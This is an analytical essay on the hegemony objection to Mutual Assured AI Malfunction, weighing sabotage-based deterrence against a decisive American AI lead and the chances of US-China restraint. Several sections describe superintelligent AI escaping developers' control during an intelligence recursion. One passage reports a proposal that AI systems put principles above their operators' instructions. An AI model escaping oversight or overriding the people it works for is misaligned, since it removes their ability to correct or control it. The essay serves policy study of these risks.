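# The US-hegemony objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)

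## What does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction ask the United States to give up?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a standoff in which states deter one another from seizing dominance through artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. Its proponents want the United States to accept that threat to its own projects and to make the same threat against others. Hawkish critics raise the hegemony objection, which holds that the United States should instead build a lead so large that rivals can neither catch up nor resist. They argue that an American-led outcome is safer and that China would break any limits it accepted.

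Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. Their strategy has three pillars. The first is deterrence through MAIM, which is aimed at other great powers. The second, nonproliferation, aims to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI systems away from terrorists and small hostile states. The third, competitiveness, covers the use of AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

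### Why rivals would fear a lone superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry most about reaching it through an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. AI that only helps human researchers does not count. They give the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. In theory, 10,000 copies of it would do a million researcher-years of work in one calendar year. Real progress would be far smaller, since experiments need chips and some steps have to wait for others. But a tenfold speedup would be enough for their argument, because it would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

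At that pace a small lead can become a large one. If research runs ten times faster, a state that starts six months early will have done five years' worth of research, at the old pace, by the time its rival begins. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubted that either side could pull decisively ahead, because American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at Hendrycks's centre, answered that a country which unlocked recursion could leap ahead from there. It is uncertain whether a recursion would keep going or soon level off. Hendrycks and Khoja make the narrower argument that most of the leading AI companies are planning for one, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

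The gravest military worry is that a state with superintelligence might find ways to escape nuclear retaliation. Under Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), each nuclear power keeps enough weapons out of an enemy's reach, for example on submarines and mobile launchers, to devastate an attacker after absorbing a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues list several possible ways around this: a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI that locates every mobile launcher, and missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives a first strike. These are conjectures, and undoing MAD would be difficult. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up all military research at once, so a rival could not know in advance which of its safeguards would fail.

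They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure or a new generation of drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have complete dominance, because nuclear deterrents would no longer protect its rivals and it could decide their fate. An intelligence service watching a foreign datacenter would find the two levels harder to tell apart than these definitions suggest. AI researchers capable of designing the drones could also work on finding the submarines that carry nuclear weapons, so a government that sees a rival approaching the lower level has reason to fear the higher one.

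### How the deterrent works

The argument for MAIM begins with a dilemma, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* sets out. A state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, but if it loses control, so that nobody can direct or stop the system, every state is in danger, including the builder. Rivals therefore have a motive to interfere whether they expect the builder to keep control or lose it.

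Rivals also have the means to disrupt AI projects. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot datacenters that are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax". Hendrycks and colleagues call any act of disruption against a rival's AI project a maiming attack. Their escalation ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical strikes on datacenters to wider hostilities beyond AI. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues against an AI race, also reads physical strikes as a last resort.

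This capacity for sabotage works as a deterrent because a government has little reason to fund a bid for dominance that it expects its rivals to wreck. As a result, no government makes such a bid.

MAIM deters by pre-emption, whereas MAD, which its name echoes, deters by retaliation. Under MAD, a state that launches a nuclear attack suffers one in return. Under MAIM, rivals act before the dangerous project is complete, which Hendrycks and Khoja liken to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They use this difference to answer several criticisms. Nuclear retaliation requires a state to know who attacked it and to have weapons left, but sabotage of an AI project requires neither, and a developer may fear sabotage even if the culprit would never be identified.

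The threat of pre-emption may not deter a reckless leader, though. Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and colleagues pointed out that a state loses roughly the same thing, its AI programme, whether it halts the programme or suffers a maiming attack. Under MAD, a reckless leader could lose whole cities, but under MAIM the leader could lose only a project that deterrence would have ruled out anyway, and so might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede the point. They reply that if a rival raced regardless, threats tied to especially risky methods, above all a recursion, would still push it toward safer ones, and the money it spent on protection would not be available for research. That argument supports slowing and steering a determined rival, which is less than the original promise that nobody would make the bid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that they do not believe a state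 would race at all costs if it expected a robust response.

### What the United States keeps, and what it gives up

MAIM leaves much of American AI policy untouched. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to manufacture advanced chips at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan would not cut off its supply, and to make immigration easier for AI scientists. They also want it to adopt AI-enabled weapons and, with care, to bring AI into military command. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that presented the paper in the week of its release, calls for stronger export controls on chips, more capacity for cyberattack and closer surveillance of adversaries' AI programmes. None of these policies requires parity with China, and the op-ed describes MAIM as "designed to maintain strategic advantage".

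The United States would give up trying to gain a strategic monopoly, and with it any recursion that it runs alone. Hendrycks and Khoja treat recursion as a red line, a development that would bring a response. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves, they write, "disruption would clearly be warranted". Beijing would see an American fleet the same way. According to the op-ed in TIME, the United States might threaten cyberattacks if China reached the brink of superintelligence first, and Americans should expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to respond similarly if the United States got close.

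Restraining AI development abroad thus means restraining it at home too. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with smarter-than-human AI, includes limits on domestic AI development in the regime. *Against racing to AGI* reaches the same conclusion, arguing that a state in a race hopes to slow its adversary down, whereas mutual deterrence slows both.

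The United States would also have to limit how well it protects its AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against shielding a project from sabotage ("hardening") through physical defences, security, dispersal or secrecy where rivals could see this as a drastic escalation. This kind of deterrence only works if each state can disrupt the other's projects. The United States would therefore accept that China can disable its most advanced datacenters, and would build them far from cities so that an attack on one would be less likely to grow into a wider war.

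Hendrycks and colleagues still want companies to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI system, against theft by terrorists and other rogue actors. They consider protection against a rival superpower much harder to achieve and much less urgent. But defences against sabotage may improve even if no one sets out to improve them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better AI-driven monitoring could make covert sabotage infeasible. If frontier projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. Governments would then have to deliberately preserve a vulnerability that exists today by default, and they seldom choose to leave their most valuable assets exposed.

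Both concessions follow from Hendrycks and colleagues' preference for a multipolar regime, in which several powers can check each other, over a unipolar one, in which one state holds superintelligence and the power that comes with it. They warn that a state with a strategic monopoly could use AI-driven surveillance to sustain "an unshakable totalitarian regime", and their concern about unchecked power extends to democracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in June 2024, before anyone had proposed MAIM, that it matters a great deal which country leads.

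### A description and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues make a factual claim and a recommendation. The factual claim is that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". If so, the United States gives up very little, since its rivals can sabotage a bid for monopoly whatever Washington prefers. They criticise proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence for this reason. In questions and answers attached to the paper, they say they are describing this dynamic, not advocating it.

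The factual claim is not always so strong. The paper's executive summary describes states as "already approaching" such a dynamic, and the op-ed in TIME predicts that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. The prediction is easier to defend than the claim about the present. According to a reader's comment under the newsletter, the journalist Robert Wright argued that, if AI forecasts were right, a rational adversary should already have begun sabotaging American projects. The apparent absence of such attacks is evidence against MAIM being fully in effect, but it does not refute MAIM, because sabotage may have gone undetected and rivals may be waiting for a recursion to begin.

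Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states preserve mutual vulnerability and make it less dangerous through measures that include clear escalation ladders, open communication about red lines, and inspections that let each side see what the other is building. These measures are meant to stabilize what they describe as a "default regime of unstructured preemption", in which frightened governments act on poor information. They have little faith in voluntary halts because they think wary rivals would reject them without a robust way to detect and stop violations.

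Someone who favours American dominance can accept everything Mutual Assured AI Malfunction claims about how vulnerable American AI projects are and still reject its recommendation to leave them that way. For them, the natural response is to protect the projects quickly, for example by fortifying datacenters.

Hendrycks and colleagues changed their wording on how much actual sabotage the regime involves. The executive summary of March 2025 says that states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The April revision says that such states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The revision replaces sabotage with the threat of it, and narrows the target from competing projects to destabilizing ones. The narrower target matters to the United States, which wants to keep competing and would otherwise have to regard any strong AI project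 as a legitimate target for sabotage.

The revision is incomplete, however. In the April abstract, rivals still respond to a bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage", whereas a statement from the Center for AI Safety refers to "the threat of preventive sabotage". The threat cannot be fully separated from the act, because it deters rivals only if they believe the state would carry it out. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja still described states disrupting any project they perceived as an imminent threat.

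MAIM would have the United States postpone superintelligence rather than renounce it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify more reliably. Deterrence is supposed to help bring that about, because governments that can disable each other's AI projects have leverage to demand inspections and a reason to accept them. Hendrycks and colleagues end their paper by sketching what might follow. In their sketch, AI makes countries richer, trade gives them more to lose from conflict, and relations between the great powers ease. States could then begin a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, slowly and under joint supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. The United States would reach superintelligence later than it could by racing unopposed, and it would have to share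 both the controls and the proceeds.

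## Why do some argue that a decisive American lead would be safer?

Hendrycks and colleagues want to gain time by having the great powers hold one another back. Advocates of a decisive American lead also want time, but they would get it by putting the United States so far ahead that it could afford to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). His argument has four premises:

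1. Superintelligence would compress decades of military progress into a few years, because a state could set billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on weapons.
2. A lead of one to three years could therefore be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991.
3. A dictatorship that gained such power could make its rule permanent.
4. A lead of about two years would let the leader slow down at dangerous moments, whereas a lead of two months would not.

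He concludes that the United States and its democratic allies must reach superintelligence first, and by a wide margin.

### From the Gulf War to permanent dictatorship

In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with roughly as many troops, tanks and guns as the US-led coalition and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

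He expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the previous pace, a lead of two or three years would open a gap as large as the one in the Gulf War. A one-year lead, the low end of his range, would give only about ten years of progress, so it would open that gap only if the pace were faster.

China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks the leading state could destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before they were used, for instance by sending mouse-sized drones to sabotage launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about the same possibility. They largely agree with Aschenbrenner about what superintelligence might do, but disagree with him about whether any state should try to develop it alone.

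*Against racing to AGI* questions whether a modest lead would be enough to dominate a rival. If AI improves in many small steps, a state at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one close behind it. A rival could also stay close by stealing the leader's model or training its own model on the leader's outputs.

The third premise is that AI could remove a check on dictators. They have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a revolt. Aschenbrenner fears that robotic forces would obey a single leader perfectly, while AI systems watched every citizen for signs of dissent. He writes that he trusts democracy because it leaves room for experiment and for correcting mistakes. A permanent dictatorship would end that process. His case does not rest on American values being better, and he writes that he does not know what the right values are.

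### How a lead could buy safety

The fourth premise makes the objection about safety as well as power. During a recursion, developers might find that the methods that controlled one generation of AI fail on the next. Aschenbrenner suggests that they might then need to pause for six months or move much of their computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Either step would use up part of the lead, and he calls using it this way "cashing in".

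A state that is two years ahead can pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, even if its rival keeps going. A state with a two-month lead would end up four months behind if it did the same, so its government would refuse to pause. Aschenbrenner expects that in such a close race the United States would "almost certainly" rush through its own intelligence explosion, whatever the danger.

A leader could also impose safety rules on everyone else. Aschenbrenner's model for this is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with military power. He thinks a treaty between equals would be too easy to break.

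Someone who cared only about keeping AI under control, and not about which country won, could accept this argument. It also competes directly with MAIM, which relies on fear of sabotage to slow every state, whereas Aschenbrenner relies on one state to slow itself.

### Leading the market and holding a monopoly

Many Americans who want to "win" the AI race want commercial leadership, with the best models and chips and the most customers, rather than the strategic monopoly Aschenbrenner means. A country that trails commercially keeps its nuclear deterrent and its independence, but it would lose both under a rival's strategic monopoly. MAIM rules out only the monopoly. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar distinction. It describes a general technological advantage over China as the dominant aim in American politics, and argues that the United States can pursue that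 advantage without racing to superintelligence.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closer to Aschenbrenner's position. In November 2024 it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the proposal as a bid for superintelligence and a strategic monopoly, although the recommendation, as Katzke and Futerman quote it, mentions only AGI. But a state with AGI could use it to start a recursion, so Beijing would have little reason to be reassured by the narrower wording.

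Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies to lead in AI. In October 2024 he called for the coalition to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he hoped would bring about an "eternal 1991". In January 2025 he argued that export controls on chips could leave only the United States and its allies with the most capable models for a time. He thought this lead might last because AI can help build better AI, but he was unsure that it would.

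Amodei's more recent statements put more weight on caution. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Anthropic also maintained in 2026 that democracies must lead, and said this was largely a matter of not squandering an advantage they already have. This aim is more modest than the commission's, but if the lead became durable and military, it could end in the same monopoly.

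The US government's position is harder to classify. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and describes victory for the United States and its allies as imperative. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the plan assumes that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. The article argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes "breakaway tech dominance" as the default, though often implicit, ambition of many leaders. Officials in Beijing could take talk of winning to mean a monopoly on power even if officials in Washington meant exports and investment.

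Some proposals for American leadership are commercial. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, recommends low regulation, competitive taxes and strong trade partnerships, and warns that heavy-handed attempts to slow China would probably backfire. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, wants Washington to keep its lead through close relations with AI companies and rules that support innovation, and considers superintelligence possible but far from certain. Neither proposal requires the United States to defeat China's nuclear deterrent, so both could coexist with MAIM.

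Commercial leadership may not produce a monopoly. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable commodities, and reports that recent Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones. This is good evidence against a large lead in released products, but weaker evidence about a recursion, which a company could begin with unreleased systems.

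### Who rejects MAIM by name?

Few critics seem to have rejected MAIM by name because they want American dominance. The economist Sebastien Laye comes closest in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, where he writes that the United States "can and should lead" and doubts the comparison with nuclear weapons. But he also expects China to trail closely, calls MAIM a "valuable conceptual scaffold" and urges policymakers to take it seriously.

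Garrison Moratto is more critical of the nuclear analogy. In *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* (republished by Watts Up With That? as *Infinite Friction*), Moratto (2026) argues that stability will come only from control "of the continuum" and rejects a static balance of power negotiated along the lines of old nuclear doctrines. MAIM is only partly such a balance, since Hendrycks and colleagues think it can arise without lengthy treaty negotiations.

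The hegemony objection is therefore largely a reconstruction from arguments for American leadership, most of which were not made in response to MAIM. Critics who address MAIM directly, such as Wildeford and Delaney, mostly doubt that it would work.

### Could the winner control what it built?

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a state could win the race and still lose control of its AI. They write that losing control in a "full-throttle" recursion is "highly likely and the default", even with the best existing safeguards. Developers would have to control the first generation of AI systems that do the research, and current safeguards are not reliable enough for that. Developers also could not rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking the disaster they wanted to prevent, and they might not get a second attempt if they failed.

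Aschenbrenner could accept all of this, because he wants the United States to have a long lead so that it does not have to run a recursion at full speed. The dispute is therefore over whether a state in a race would choose to slow down.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivalry to make governments more reckless, and they illustrate this with the first atomic bomb. Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the real risk below that. In an AI race, officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control, at least about 33,000 times Compton's limit, because falling behind seemed worse.

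Katzke and Futerman illustrate why a government might take such a gamble. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with national survival would therefore build it.

Compton's own example fits less neatly. Hendrycks and colleagues place it after Germany's defeat, so in their account he was cautious when there was no rival. But Compton later described the choice as one between that risk and a German victory, and Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis". He seems to have kept to a strict limit even with the Nazis in mind. This shows that rivalry need not overwhelm caution, though one physicist's choice is weak evidence of how governments will behave.

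The people building AI today appear to tolerate far more risk than Compton did. In *We're all going to die?*, Gunitsky (2026) lists estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, including 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Amodei, who both run companies that develop frontier AI. Gunitsky warns that such numbers express personal confidence and give an illusion of precision. Nobody can yet calculate the risk of a recursion the way Compton's colleagues could calculate theirs from physics.

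Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race make a loss of control both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is. An AI that could overwhelm every foreign military could also overwhelm the military of the country that built it. A decisive advantage also probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep pace or intervene if AI improved gradually. That jump would leave developers very little time to replace control methods that had stopped working.

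This argument challenges Aschenbrenner's fourth premise. The leader could use its two-year lead to make the jump more slowly, but that would give rivals more time to see defeat coming. Katzke and Futerman think China might tolerate an American project if China believed it could win the race itself. In that case the race would be close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

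### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing weakens "capability restraint", the ability to stop or slow AI development when it becomes unsafe. Much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, and a test is of little use if the developer cannot act on a bad result. Racing also leaves less time for research. If it doubled the pace of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaced it.

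Supporters of racing answer that alignment research needs advanced AI, both to study and to use as a research assistant, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. This argument is reasonable for technical work but applies less well to laws and institutions, which, according to the paper, are likely to adapt slowly however capable AI becomes.

These dangers may not deter a government from racing, even on the paper's own numbers. The paper gives each of two states 3 points if neither races. If only one races, that state gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, reduced from 2 to account for the added risks. Each state still does better by racing, whatever the other does. The case against racing therefore needs further support, and the paper offers doubts about the size of the prize and the claim that one state's restraint can influence the other's.

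OpenAI's treatment of one of its safety teams is some evidence of how developers behave under competition. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never kept the promise. But OpenAI was in a close commercial race, and Aschenbrenner himself predicts that safety will suffer in close races, so the episode doesn't establish what a government with a two-year lead would do.

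Such a government would also have to know that it had a two-year lead. Aschenbrenner thinks security at American AI companies is so poor that China could steal their key algorithms, or even the finished models. An unnoticed theft could cut the lead from two years to a few months. Officials who feared this might keep developing AI at full speed even if their lead was intact. Aschenbrenner proposes locking down the companies quickly, which would make theft harder but could not assure the government that none had occurred.

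Domestic politics might also prevent a pause. The Washington Examiner's *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* argues that the country can no longer risk government restraints or licensing, because every delay helps Xi Jinping. The article shares Aschenbrenner's fear of Chinese dominance but omits his reason for wanting time to spare. A president who had won support for a race on those terms would find it hard to announce a six-month pause partway through.

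Even so, the fourth premise is right that a state with a long lead can choose to pause alone, while a state with no lead would fall behind if it did. This is a good argument against unilateral restraint, which MAIM does not require. To show that American dominance would be safer than MAIM, Aschenbrenner would also need reason to expect the leading state to act cautiously when nobody could force it to.

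### Would American dominance be safe for Americans and their allies?

Aschenbrenner argues that obedient machines and total surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent, and these would work as well for an American leader as for a Chinese one. He concedes that it will be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to use such power, but he hopes that the American constitutional tradition will hold.

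Katzke and Futerman doubt that a decisive American lead would be safer. Whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over China, so a coup would become much easier. As a safeguard, they suggest that the system would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Deciding on those principles would take time and public debate, but a race encourages speed and secrecy.

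Some critics agree with Aschenbrenner that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but object that the United States might not remain democratic after winning. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei urges democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like autocracies, and that his main worry about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". One can therefore support an American lead and still want strict limits on how Americans use it, but those limits would have to be in place before anyone became powerful enough to ignore them.

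America's allies would face a similar problem. Aschenbrenner describes a lead held by an alliance of democracies, but Hendrycks and colleagues define a strategic monopoly as belonging to one state. Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons, and a system that could neutralize China's deterrent could probably neutralize theirs. They would then depend on American goodwill under every future president. Sharing control of the system would protect them better, but it would also give foreign spies more places to steal it from.

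## Would China honour restraint, and does MAIM depend on it?

The dangers of an American monopoly would matter less if the only alternative were an agreement that China was sure to break. Aschenbrenner bases this half of the hegemony objection, that China would break an agreement, mainly on incentives. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and his argument would hold even if its intentions were ordinary.

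### Why a treaty between equals might not hold

Suppose the United States and China agree not to start a recursion. If a lead of a few months is enough to dominate, either government could win by secretly breaking the agreement. Each is therefore tempted to cheat, and has to fear losing if the other does. Aschenbrenner calls this problem "breakout", which means abandoning an agreed restraint, often secretly, to gain a decisive lead before others can respond.

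He doesn't think better understanding of AI would help, because governments that took the technology seriously enough to worry about its safety would also see how much power it offered. He considers a treaty on AI safety "fanciful" and points to the poor record of climate treaties, which he thinks address a much easier problem.

Some arms control has worked, and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that those agreements were stable, meaning neither side could gain much by cheating. The agreements of the 1980s cut nuclear arsenals substantially but left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. If two countries have 5,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 500 more, the other can still destroy it, so the cheater gains almost nothing. If both had disarmed completely, ten hidden warheads would give the cheater a nuclear monopoly.

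Fast technical change can make an agreement unstable too, because a new weapon can upset a balance that looked safe when the parties signed. Aschenbrenner's example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the leading naval powers' battleships and, in his view, made relations less stable. An AI treaty would have both weaknesses if he is right that a small lead could be decisive. If a lead of months matters less than he thinks, as *Against racing to AGI* suggests, a country would gain less by cheating and a treaty would be easier to keep.

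*Against racing to AGI* describes a game in which mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each state, a mutual race is worth 1 to each, and a lone race is worth 4 to the racer and 0 to its rival. These scores give a rough idea of how much detection an agreement would need. Suppose a state that cheats ends up in an ordinary race, worth 1 point, if its rival catches it in time. If the chance of that is *p*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* is above one third. But if winning alone is worth 10 points, cheating is worth 10 − 9*p*, and *p* has to be above seven ninths, or about 78%. The numbers are arbitrary, but an agreement needs better detection when racing alone would give a state a more decisive lead.

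Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the game above, both states do prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, by 3 points to 1. But restraint beats cheating only if cheating is likely to fail or the prize is worth less than it looks. Fear of losing control could lower the prize's value. If a lone racer had more than a 25% chance of losing control and getting nothing, the prize of 4 would be worth less than 3 on average, even if nobody would detect the cheating. Each state would still want some assurance about the other, because a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0.

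### What MAIM relies on instead of trust

Hendrycks and Khoja trust promises about as little as Aschenbrenner does. They write that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. They have little faith in voluntary halts for the same reason, so MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to secure restraint.

This is an attempt to recreate the conditions of Aschenbrenner's stable case. The ability to sabotage takes the place of the thousands of warheads, because it keeps a small amount of cheating from being worthwhile. The comparison is limited because warheads still deter after a rival has finished cheating, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds.

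Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to enforceable agreements in stages. At first, each state would rely on its own spying and sabotage. Because bad information could lead to an attack, both sides would have a reason to be more open with each other. They could then verify where AI hardware is located and use AI to help inspect datacenters. Better information would let them set red lines earlier, with a wider safety margin, and enforce finer restrictions.

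Hendrycks and Khoja reverse the usual order of a treaty, in which governments make promises and then work out how to check them. They doubt that states would rush to build verification without a strong reason, and they expect the threat of sabotage to provide one. Their argument requires China to believe that the United States could find and stop a forbidden project, but it doesn't require China to be trustworthy at any stage.

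### Could a rival detect a breakout in time?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either country could watch the other well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he warns that a state might miss an advance and let its rival achieve dominance, or mistake harmless activity for a threat and attack without cause. In his example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service.

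Part of the difficulty is that chips and datacenters are easier to track than advances in algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost considerably less than its American counterparts, partly because of better algorithms. Arnold takes the surprise as a sign that intelligence agencies could miss an important advance. R1 is only partial evidence that they could miss a recursion, which might need much more hardware. But a satellite image of a datacenter doesn't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

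Closer monitoring brings risks. Spies who can monitor a project can often steal from it, so a government may treat monitoring as an attempt to catch up. States could also spread false information to make their progress look slower than it is. Arnold fears that each side might then expect its rival to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first. AI-assisted verification could reduce this uncertainty, but he objects that MAIM should not depend on tools that do not yet exist.

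He also thinks Chinese AI companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones. At least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, and their security is poor. Leading Chinese firms release many models openly, which helps foreign analysts, but they have close ties to a state that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. An American who distrusts China could therefore grant that MAIM needs no promises from Beijing and still object that China would detect an American breakout more easily than the United States would detect a Chinese one.

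Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, and a state seeking a decisive lead would also need to know how far behind its rival was. But MAIM relies on detection where a treaty relies on trust, so its proponents have to address poor visibility. Arnold still calls MAIM a necessary starting point, and wants governments to track more signs of progress, such as new algorithms, and to set clear thresholds for action.

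Even a state with good intelligence might not have time to act. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. If waiting for a recursion did turn out to leave too little time, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier red line.

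The fallback is sensible, but it depends on inspections that the plan introduces only in its later stages. Until then, states would have to notice a recursion through espionage, decide that it was real and act, and nobody knows how long they would have. A few months might be enough time for a government that had prepared a cyberattack in advance, but too little for one that first had to settle an argument among its intelligence agencies.

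The same uncertainty affects the argument for breakout. If a recursion takes years, rivals have longer to discover it and a cheater is less likely to get ahead undetected. If it takes weeks, cheating becomes very tempting and sabotage may come too late. So Aschenbrenner's worry about treaties and Abecassis's worry about MAIM would tend to be right or wrong together.

The claim that China would break a treaty is a weak objection to MAIM, because MAIM's proponents never expected an unenforced treaty to hold. An objection about secrecy is much stronger, because MAIM could fail if China hid a recursion or completed one too quickly. So far, Hendrycks and Khoja have done more to show how detection might improve than to show that it is adequate now.

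### What the two governments said in 2026

The American and Chinese governments talked about AI more in 2026, but the agreements they announced did not limit how fast either could develop it. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a report by Tsinghua University's CISS, a Chinese security research centre. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the two agreed in September to create a channel for discussing AI safety.

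They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. In the same account, Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI.

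Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", a remark that jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, quotes from the American broadcaster NPR. Xinhua's account does not mention guardrails. NPR reporter Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, found few concrete results beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues.

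Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific description of what Trump and Xi agreed, saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters story on AsiaOne, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by the end of the month neither government had explained how this would work. Even a perfectly kept pledge would do little about breakout, because a state could have a human approve every strike and still run a recursion that made its rivals defenceless.

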